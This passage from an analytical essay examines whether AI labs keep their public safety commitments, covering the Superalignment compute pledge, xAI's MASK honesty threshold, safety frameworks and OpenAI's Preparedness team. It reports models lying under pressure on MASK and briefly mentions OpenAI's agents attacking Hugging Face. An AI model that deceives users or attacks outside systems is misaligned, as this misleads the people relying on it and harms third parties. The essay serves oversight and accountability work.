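ChatGPT's release influenced opinions about OpenAI's commitment to safety, although the company had not meant it as a statement about safety. Rosenstock makes the general point that companies do not get to choose which of their actions outsiders treat as ethically informative. The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Signals are statements or actions that a government uses to influence what others think of it. They are not credible in themselves, because honest and deceitful governments can both use them. Indices are statements or actions that observers believe are closely tied to a government's real intentions or abilities,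 such as private messages that an outsider intercepts. Jervis also counted very costly actions as indices, so his category includes some of what economists call costly signals.

Quek gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Shortly before the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed a peaceful settlement, he received an intelligence report that the United States had ordered hospitals to prepare for casualties. Quek treats the order as a reducible cost, because the preparations would have been useful in a war. The order was probably also convincing because it looked like an instruction to hospitals and not a message to Moscow.

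An interview in which an AI lab's chief executive discusses safety is a signal. The OpenAI exit documents that Vox published in 2024 and the reported size of xAI's team for preventing major harms come closer to indices, since neither was meant to impress the public. OpenAI had written the documents for departing staff and told them to keep the terms secret.

Outsiders often see indices only because somebody leaked them, and people who leak documents tend to choose the damaging ones. An index can also lose its value once the lab knows outsiders are watching it. If journalists started ranking labs by the number of safety staff, a lab could raise its rank by giving existing employees safety titles.

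### What outsiders can get wrong

The public may respond to costs differently than in the models. In December 2017, Quek asked 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory. He told them that the threat had cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a scale of 0 to 10, and varied the type of cost. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. For sunk, installment and tied-hands costs, a cost of 2 made the threat no more credible than a cost of 0, while a cost of 10 made it much more credible. Only reducible costs had an effect at 2.

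A fictional war differs greatly from an AI lab, and the participants knew the exact cost, which outsiders usually have to guess. But if people judge labs in the same way, they may overlook the most useful signals. In the example with the penalty, the public might ignore the honest promise because it costs the careful lab only 4, but be impressed by an uninformative project that costs every lab 9. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments, so the lab and its audience may disagree about what was expensive.

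Labs also have mixed motives. When a lab warns that its new model is dangerous, it is also telling customers that the model is powerful. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* considers the cynics' question of why Anthropic released its Fable model if Mythos, another of its models, is so dangerous. The article finds the company's actions understandable but its justification for them unusual. A safety measure can be sincere and still benefit the lab commercially, and customers may be right to prefer a careful supplier. But a careless lab would also adopt a measure that pays for itself, so to learn about safety culture, outsiders need cases in which the lab lost something it could not expect to earn back.

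A signal can also become outdated. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe a "power shift" problem, in which the gains from breaking a commitment grow so large that costs that once looked serious no longer deter anyone. In the example of the labs, a cost of 14 deters a careless lab from imitating a careful one when trust is worth 10, but not when trust is worth 20. A patient lab might even behave well for years so that it could exploit its reputation later.

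Patell and Guest also describe a "type shift" problem, in which intentions may change because new people take over or because the old ones change their minds. They are writing about governments, but labs probably change faster. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude is evidence about the people who ran the company in 2022, when it was a small start-up. How much we can infer from it about the much larger company of 2026 depends on how many of those people still make the decisions and whether they still think the same way. Patell and Guest suggest that when costs are too weak to make a signal credible, a government could make the harmful action difficult or impossible for itself. For a lab, that would mean giving up some of its freedom to decide.

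Finally, a costly signal shows what a lab is willing to give up for safety, but is weak evidence of its competence. Brundage lists what outsiders would need to be confident of before they could regard a developer as harmless. The developer must not be planning to harm anyone, and outsiders must be able to see in good time if this changes. Its statements about risks and about how people use its technology must be complete and accurate. It must also avoid causing a catastrophe by accident, enabling others to cause one, or letting thieves steal a dangerous model, all of which takes more than good intentions. A lab could delay a model by three months at great expense and spend the time on a test that misses the dangerous behaviour. The delay would be evidence that its managers put safety ahead of revenue, but outsiders would have to examine the test to find the mistake.

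## Have labs kept the promises that outsiders can check?

A public promise constrains a lab only if somebody notices when the lab breaks it. The labs have made many safety promises since 2023, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Promise | What an outsider needs to detect a breach |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy by February 2025 | A calendar and the lab's website |
| Release only models that lie on fewer than half the questions in a test | The lab's own score, if it publishes one |
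| Give a safety team 20% of the lab's computing power | Internal records, or somebody who has seen them |
| "Empower" trust and safety teams | An agreed meaning of "empower" |

The last promise in the table commits its maker to almost nothing that outsiders can check, and others are only partly checkable. For example, outsiders will see whether OpenAI lets in embedded evaluators, as Altman pledged in 2026, but it will be harder to tell whether the evaluators get everything they ask for.

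### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangerous behaviour, with outside help
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect their models' weights from theft
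- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- study the risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change.

The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check this using public documents. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had met the indicator. News reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

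The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple did worst, with 13%. The companies scored highest on identifying AI-generated content, at 92%, but half of them got these points automatically because they had no audio or image models. The other eight averaged 84%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Only the lower figure can be right. The top three companies scored 67%, and even if the other two that scored above zero had matched them, the average would have been 21%.

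These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ a lot from what they did. A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments involved publishing anything, and a lab has good reason not to describe in detail how it guards its weights. A lab with an excellent secret programme against insider theft would score the same as a lab with none. Some of the companies barely develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect.

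A point does not prove good conduct either. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues knew this, but chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them.

The indicator closest to safety culture was whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection earned the point, partly because they had written that safety assessments were built into their launch process. OpenAI, which had the highest total score, did not earn it. Outsiders cannot tell from the score whether OpenAI's team lacked authority or the company had just never published a document describing that authority.

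The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The members may well be more careful, but most are also large companies that publish a great deal, and the forum issues guidance on meeting such commitments. As with other safety scorecards, companies could score well through good paperwork. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as success, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done.

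### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute, or computing power, was scarce, and every other team wanted it too.

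The team lasted about ten months. In mid-May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the company folded the team's work into broader research. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to 20%, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips. The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their equity, as OpenAI's exit agreements were still in use. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president,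 had already replied to Leike in public, thanking him and saying that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work, with a strong emphasis on testing the models it was currently developing. The passages Kahn quotes from their reply do not mention the 20%.

Even with full access to OpenAI's records, it might be hard to show that the company had broken its promise by May 2024. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. After ten months, the team should have received

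- about 17 units, if the promise meant 20% each year
- about 4 units, if it meant 5% each year
- less than 1 unit, if OpenAI could give 1% in the first year and most of the rest in the fourth.

A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a brief summary that does not specify which compute this was a share of. If it was the compute secured by July 2023, OpenAI fell well short on the first two readings but not on the third. The company had until July 2027 to deliver, but it is hard to see how it could have kept a promise to a team that no longer existed. If it had transferred the 20% to other safety research, it could have told the public.

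### The Seoul commitments and missing reports

In May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI, made a further set of promises to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they agreed to set thresholds for acceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks enough. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. More companies signed up later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

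When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. A company could publish a decent framework and still fail this test by leaving out one element, so the companies that fell short could differ widely in how much they did.

xAI obviously fell short. Its February draft (xAI, 2025) gave the threshold for one test of virology skills as "X% (e.g. 15%)", and the company said it intended to choose its tests and thresholds in a future version. It published that version on August 20, six months late.

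The signatories also promised to be open about their models' capabilities and risks. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that in July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, then its most advanced model, without a system card. xAI did not respond when Fortune (2025) asked whether a card existed. Its first card, for Grok 4, is dated August 20, more than a month after the article. By then the public had been using the model for weeks, and anyone deciding whether to rely on it had done so without the results in the card.

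xAI was not the only lab that critics accused of being late. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a more ambiguous case from The Midas Project's Watchtower, which tracks how labs change and break their safety policies. On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. It scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had managed 31.1%. Google's policy calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", but the company did not publish any.

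A Google spokesperson told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. The spokesperson later added that Google's further evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on this new model.

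If she is right, the public used a new model for seven days without a report on it, and Google's first answer was misleading. Google may still have kept its promise to evaluate the model, since it could have done so privately. Outsiders could see that the report was missing, but they had to rely on the company's word that it had done the evaluations.

### xAI's honesty threshold

In the framework it published in August, xAI (2025) made an unusually clear promise to deploy a system only if the system's dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. The testers put a model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie and record its answer. They then ask it separately what it believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of the test's 1,000 questions on which the model's beliefs are consistent but its answer under pressure contradicts them.

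This standard was lenient, since a model could pass while lying on 49% of the questions. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk from misaligned AI, and notes that xAI had not replied to the criticism. A pass would therefore show little about how dangerous a model is. But outsiders can still use the scores, which xAI published itself, to check whether xAI follows its own rules.

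| Model | Date of xAI's report | Dishonesty rate | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 20, 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 26, 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 19, 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 19, 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 17, 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 17, 2025 | 46% | Yes |
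| Grok 4.20 | April 7, 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |

The first breach involved a coding model. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated six days after the framework, and the company announced the model's release two days later, on August 28, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI releases agentic coding model aimed at high speed* (2025). Without mentioning the threshold, xAI said in the card that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the company had designed the model for programming and did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant.

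This explanation has some merit, because a programmer's assistant has fewer chances to mislead the public than a chatbot. But xAI acknowledged in the same card that people could use the model for general conversation. Gallagher also argues that a model that carries out tasks by itself may pose a greater risk of loss of control, the risk the threshold was meant to address.

xAI had also left itself an exception in the framework. It said that for some types of release, the benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a particular test, and gave the example of letting trusted defenders use a model that is good at hacking. The company could have tried to apply this to its coding model, but it didn't cite the exception in the card.

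Gallagher does not mention the second breach, which appears in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). This model lied on 63% of the questions with its reasoning switched off, and xAI could not give the same excuse because the model is general-purpose. xAI found that adding an instruction to be truthful reduced the rate to 54%, which was still too high. The company had said in its framework that it directly instructs its models not to deceive users. In one place, the card says that xAI had implemented such an instruction, but in another it says that the instructions xAI actually deployed did not include one.

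Grok 4.1 passed narrowly. Gallagher calls its 49% an honesty rate, but xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows that it was the dishonesty rate. If we treat the 1,000 questions as a random sample, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1000) ≈ 0.03

so the true rate could easily have been slightly above 50%. xAI had promised nothing about margins of error, though, so the model met the threshold as written.

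In December 2025, xAI (2025) revised the framework to comply with California's SB 53 but did not change the wording of the threshold. The next model did much better, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) says that the company had modified the test and does not explain how. It compares the new score with Grok 4's 43%, the same figure as in the earlier card. If xAI did not retest Grok 4 on the modified version, some of the improvement may come from the change in the test.

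The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30, 2026 no longer mentions MASK and contains no numerical threshold. xAI now promises to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable after considering all the available evidence. This may be a better way to decide, since no single test captures the risk of losing control of a model. The new version also borrows heavily from the European Union's code of practice, which could explain why xAI rewrote it. But outsiders can no longer check whether xAI has kept its promise by comparing a score with a limit.

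### What a broken promise reveals

Some of these disputes stem from poor drafting. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having a "high" capability for cyberattacks. According to Gallagher, this classification should have triggered the safeguards that OpenAI's policy requires against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the policy's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Steven Adler and the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body could settle what the policy required before the model was released.

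An honest lab can write an ambiguous sentence by mistake, but the ambiguity still benefits the lab, because it can interpret the sentence after seeing the test results. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to what the lab does next. A lab that had simply drafted its policy badly would probably correct the wording soon afterwards. xAI could have exempted coding models when it revised its framework in December 2025, but it left the threshold unchanged.

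Changed circumstances can also justify breaking a promise, for instance if a test turns out to measure the wrong thing. In that case, a lab can announce the change and its reasons before acting, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause. That isn't a breach, although people who had relied on the pledge lost as much as they would have from one. Circumstances can hardly have changed much in the six days between xAI's framework and its model card for Grok Code Fast 1, and the company was probably already testing the model when it published the threshold.

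Whether OpenAI kept its promise to the Superalignment team depends partly on when the team's compute shortage began. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost his influence in the company. That would suggest that OpenAI's leaders had once taken the promise more seriously. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start, in which case the company may never have included the 20% in its plans. OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets would probably show who is right.

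Outsiders rarely know what a lab intended when it made a promise, so they can rarely prove bad faith. But a breach can count against a lab's safety culture even if the lab did not lie. Perhaps the people who wrote xAI's threshold had no say over releases, or nobody checked the new model against it. Either would be an example of decoupling, and would suggest that xAI's written rules had little influence on its decisions.

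Known breaches can make an open lab look worse than a secretive one, just as reported incidents can. Watchdogs also have less reason to record kept promises than broken ones. xAI deserves some credit for publishing a score of 71.9% that it could have left out.

### What breaking a promise costs

Reputation can discipline labs only if they lose something when they break their word. The clearest loss so far has been staff. Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who left OpenAI after Sutskever and Leike, including John Schulman, a cofounder. It is unclear how many left because of the compute pledge, since Altman's return and the dispute over the exit agreements happened in the same period. The departures may also have made the next promise easier to break, because those who left were the most likely to object.

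There is little sign that customers were deterred. Microsoft lists Grok Code Fast 1 in its catalogue of AI models and refers readers to xAI's card for the risks. Oracle advertises the model's speed and low cost on its *xAI Grok Code Fast 1* page. Both companies could read the score of 71.9%. Some buyers may have turned the model down without saying so, and businesses that want help with code may reasonably care little about a test of honesty under pressure.

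Investors do not seem to have been deterred either. Gallagher puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion in early 2026, less than two years after it disbanded the Superalignment team. Nobody knows what the company would have been worth if it had kept its promises, so breaking them may still have lowered its valuation. But demand for AI grew so quickly that any loss was too small to notice.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its published policy can now be fined up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher reports that Anthropic was approaching annual revenue of $20 billion. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. A court's or regulator's finding of a violation might hurt a lab more than the fine, since customers and investors would find it harder to dismiss than a watchdog's complaint. But SB 53 leaves a lab largely free to decide what its policy requires,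 so it can reduce this risk by promising less.

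## Do safety teams, boards and policies show how decisions are made?

Most leading labs have a safety team, a committee that reviews launches and a published safety policy. These show how a lab is supposed to make decisions, but its executives may make them differently. Sociologists have studied this gap since the 1970s, mainly in schools, hospitals and government agencies.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many departments, plans and procedures that hardly affect the work because these bring legitimacy. An organisation that looks properly run finds it easier to get money, staff and official approval, so it can benefit from a structure that doesn't improve its results. In one of their examples, an employer has to send a sick worker to a doctor who follows accepted procedures, and it matters less whether the treatment works.

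A safety review that everyone expects a lab to have may also delay a launch that its managers want. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations often solve this problem by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while letting staff work much as they would without it. These organisations state their goals vaguely, leave the details to professionals and avoid inspecting the results too closely, because an inspection might show that the work does not match the formal structure.

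A lab's safety policy can have little effect on its decisions without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan argue that people keep up appearances largely by assuming in good faith that their colleagues are doing their jobs. The staff who write the policy could believe all of it even if the managers who approve releases rarely read it.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). An organisation may not carry out its policy, or it may carry out the policy faithfully but find that it does little for its stated goal. xAI's honesty threshold may illustrate both. The company broke the rule with its coding model. It followed the rule with Grok 4, but this did little for safety if critics are right that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

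Bromley and Powell expected useless policies that are faithfully followed to become more common as outsiders monitor organisations more closely, because it is easier to check that a procedure took place than that it worked. An auditor who checked whether a lab had run every test in its policy would notice if one had been skipped, but could easily miss that some of the tests were useless.

### Why the labs' policies look alike

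Organisations in the same field often end up with similar structures, which sociologists call institutional isomorphism. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell named three pressures behind it in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983):

- **coercive** pressure from governments and others on whom an organisation depends, including informal pressure
- **mimetic** pressure, when organisations that are unsure what to do copy others that seem successful
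- **normative** pressure from professions, whose members share training and contacts and move between employers.

All three can make organisations more alike without making them any better at their work.

The labs' frontier safety policies are an obvious place to look for evidence of how they make decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked the policies of 12 companies for nine elements.

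| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight or accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| When or how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
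| Testing that draws out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The policies also tend to name the same dangers, most often help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. But some, such as NVIDIA's and Cohere's, put more weight on risks in particular areas of use than on catastrophes.

Coercive pressure explains some of this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a policy that covers capability thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice calls for measurable risk tiers. Neither existed when the first companies published their policies in 2023. The promises companies made to governments at the 2024 Seoul summit were a weak, informal kind of coercion, since at least six signatories never published a policy.

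Labs probably also face mimetic pressure, the pressure to copy other organisations. DiMaggio and Powell predicted that organisations would copy each other more when they were unsure which methods lead to which results, and no lab knows which safeguards would prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. A company that had to write a policy in 2024 could model it on an existing one and be fairly safe from criticism.

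Normative pressure comes partly from METR, which introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and has since advised on and evaluated safety at several labs. Safety specialists also move between employers and may well bring their previous employer's methods with them. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* traces the career of Dylan Scandinaro, who left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in May 2025 and joined OpenAI in February 2026.

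However, careful labs that studied the same evidence would probably also write similar policies. Airlines all use checklists because they help pilots, and labs should likewise adopt a rival's good ideas. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the similarity alone whether the labs were learning or just trying to look responsible.

Companies would look more suspicious if they had copied rules that do not suit them. Cohere instead left nuclear risks and self-replicating models out of its rules, arguing that the research behind these worries is still immature. This may have been independent thinking or a convenient way to promise less, but graders who look for the usual elements would mark Cohere down either way.

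### What the policies commit labs to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI graded the same 12 companies' policies in much more detail. They took their standards from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Their 65 criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company's decisions. Scores on each criterion ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard, and a firm commitment ("we will") earned more than a tentative one ("we may consider"). One or two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed all of it.

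| Company | Overall score | Score for governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The median score was 18%. Stelling and colleagues chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach, and they say low scores may be natural in such a young field. The more informative figure is 54%, the score of a hypothetical company that adopted the best existing version of every element. It shows that most companies could promise far more without going beyond what some other company has already promised. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the hypothetical company scored 75%. That gap is harder to excuse than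 one in, say, estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because labs don't need any new science to appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor.

A policy can also be counted as including one of METR's elements while saying very little about it. xAI is counted as having a commitment to protect model weights, but Stelling and colleagues gave it 0% for its security measures because it had written only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Nine of the 12 policies address when or how often to test, but seven of the 12 scored 10% or less for how often they require testing, so at least four of those nine say almost nothing specific about frequency. Meyer and Rowan would have expected this kind of vagueness.

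On risk culture, 8 of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower. NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%, for describing how it builds risk awareness into engineers' daily work and holds regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI came next with 50% each, Anthropic for mandatory information security training and xAI for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

xAI's joint second place shows the limits of the method, since the company's team for preventing major harms was reportedly tiny for most of 2025. Stelling and colleagues set out to grade texts and not conduct, so their scores have the same weakness as those for the White House commitments. They also warn that a required process might be badly designed. The low scores for risk culture show only that most companies wrote little about it.

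SaferAI had also helped G42 write its policy, which ranked third. The researchers disclose this, and they published their reasoning for all 780 scores so that others can check it. Anthropic and xAI have since replaced the policies the researchers scored.

Even a detailed safety structure may leave the decision to someone outside it. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff who review test results and advise the company's leaders on safeguards. But OpenAI's policy also lets the leaders decide without the group. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says that the company's risk determinations may be reviewed with the group, not that they must be. Outsiders cannot learn from the policy how often the leaders have gone ahead without the group or against its advice.

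### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models and protect against them. Its first head was Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. NBC Los Angeles reported that OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning in July 2024, less than a week before a group of senators wrote to Altman about safety. The company said he would still work on core AI safety.

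His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, lasted about eight months. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that he announced on LinkedIn in April 2025 that he had become an intern on a healthcare team three weeks earlier. OpenAI replied that he had been closely involved in preparing the next version of its safety policy, that it had brought all governance under the Safety Advisory Group, and that several teams now shared the preparedness work.

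In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness with a base salary of up to $555,000. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) reports that Altman announced Scandinaro's appointment to the job on February 3. Altman wrote that he would "sleep better tonight" and that the two of them would make the changes needed "across our entire company".

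Within six months, the structure changed again. The head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 during what PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) calls a larger leadership shake-up. Chen's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its research and safety teams under one executive. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Adnkronos's *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, which relays the report, Scandinaro would stay and focus on AI systems that can improve themselves.

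OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety. ETV Bharat received the same statement for its article *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

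Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for areas such as biology and cyber. The dispute is over whether this amounts to disbanding OpenAI's preparedness team. In April 2025, OpenAI had already described the work as spread over several teams, so the change may have been smaller than the headlines suggested.

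Constantin objects that, under this arrangement, no single team now has the whole picture. That could matter if a model fell just short of the threshold in several areas and nobody was responsible for adding up the risks. But a specialist who works inside the cyber team may hear about a problem earlier than one in a separate department. NVIDIA earned its high mark for risk culture by describing a similar arrangement.

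The turnover is harder to defend. If the Financial Times is right about Scandinaro's new focus, none of the three heads kept the job for a full year, and a head who leaves after a few months has little time to learn which managers ignore the rules. But people often change jobs in AI, and Altman probably wouldn't have publicized the appointment so heavily if he had planned to reverse it by the summer, so he may have changed his mind.

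Some former OpenAI employees think the formal structure mattered little. One told Obsolete that at a certain point Madry was the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". Another wrote that they could "never really tell what we had promised" or whether anyone was working on it. These accounts closely resemble decoupling, but both sources are anonymous and neither was describing OpenAI in 2026.

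OpenAI's account of testing GPT-4o in spring 2024 supports the opposite view. A company representative quoted in the Sun Journal said that the Preparedness team had the full support of top executives. Expecting little time for the tests, he had agreed with company leaders in April that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. The team also held rehearsals and had people ready in several cities to run the tests, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. If this is accurate, the executives had given the team money and a way to stop the newer version. Outsiders can't tell whether the executives would have used the fallback, because OpenAI found nothing it considered alarming enough to require it.

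### The GPT-4 test in India

A launch that bypassed the board meant to review it would be the clearest sign of decoupling. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly had such a case in 2022. In a 2023 statement to the British government, Microsoft described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes the two companies had established in 2021 to review powerful models before release. It said they had used these processes for several models, including GPT-4.

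A New Yorker investigation from April 2026 found that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test.

In February 2023, well before the New Yorker's report, Microsoft had given a different account of its tests in India. It told Semafor (*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*) that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models", and had used what it learned to improve Bing. In that statement, Microsoft did not mention the board or rule out a later test of GPT-4.

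Microsoft's statement about the board may also be true, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 before its worldwide release even if an earlier test in one country had bypassed it. But an outsider reading the statement in 2023 would have concluded that the board controlled when the public first got access to a new model. If the New Yorker is right, the board did not have that control, and the people who knew this worked for the two companies. One bypassed review does not prove that the board had no real power, since it may have changed other launches in ways that nobody has reported.

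### How structures for show can start to bind

Organisations sometimes begin to follow rules they adopted for appearances, a change researchers call recoupling. *From Ritual to Reality* (András Tilcsik, 2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country whose managers had adopted a formal budgeting system but went on distributing money by their own judgement. To make the system look convincing, they hired people trained to run it. The new staff believed in the system, and as they gained influence the agency increasingly used it for real decisions.

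Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes an American primary school where teachers had kept considerable freedom despite official demands for accountability, until a new principal began to enforce those demands. Many teachers experienced the change as turmoil and fought it. Starting to enforce a rule therefore does not necessarily improve the work, and the people who have to follow it may resist.

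AI labs hire safety researchers who tend to take the written commitments seriously, whatever the executives intended. After OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025, its former researcher Steven Adler said he was happy overall with the update but criticised the company for dropping a promise to test models that it had specially trained to be good at dangerous tasks. He could make this criticism only because OpenAI had written the promise down. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that month without a system card, it had to explain itself, and said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Critics could then compare this with other cases, such as the company's Deep Research tool, which OpenAI had called a frontier model in a safety report published weeks after the tool's release.

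The law can have the same effect, because under SB 53 a policy that began as public relations can now lead to a fine.

But a lab can also weaken rules it finds inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's draft policy from February 2025 with the final version from August. In the draft, xAI committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. In the final version, it dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may notify" law enforcement. xAI may have had good reasons, or kept its internal practice unchanged, but it did not explain the changes.

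OpenAI's Astra model offers some evidence that a written threshold affected a decision. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, said that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its policy and therefore needed stronger safeguards. A company that did not take its policy seriously could have argued for a lower level. However, OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious so soon after the Hugging Face attack, and calling a model dangerously capable is good advertising, so the policy may have had less influence than the announcement implies.

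By then OpenAI was already rewriting the policy, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August. A company would revise its rules after such an incident whether it took them seriously or found them too strict. Outsiders will therefore learn more from comparing the old and new versions than from knowing that OpenAI is revising the policy.

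### Traces of a structure that binds

A structure that affects decisions should leave traces that a decorative one does not.

| Trace | If the structure binds | If it is mostly for show |
|---|---|---|
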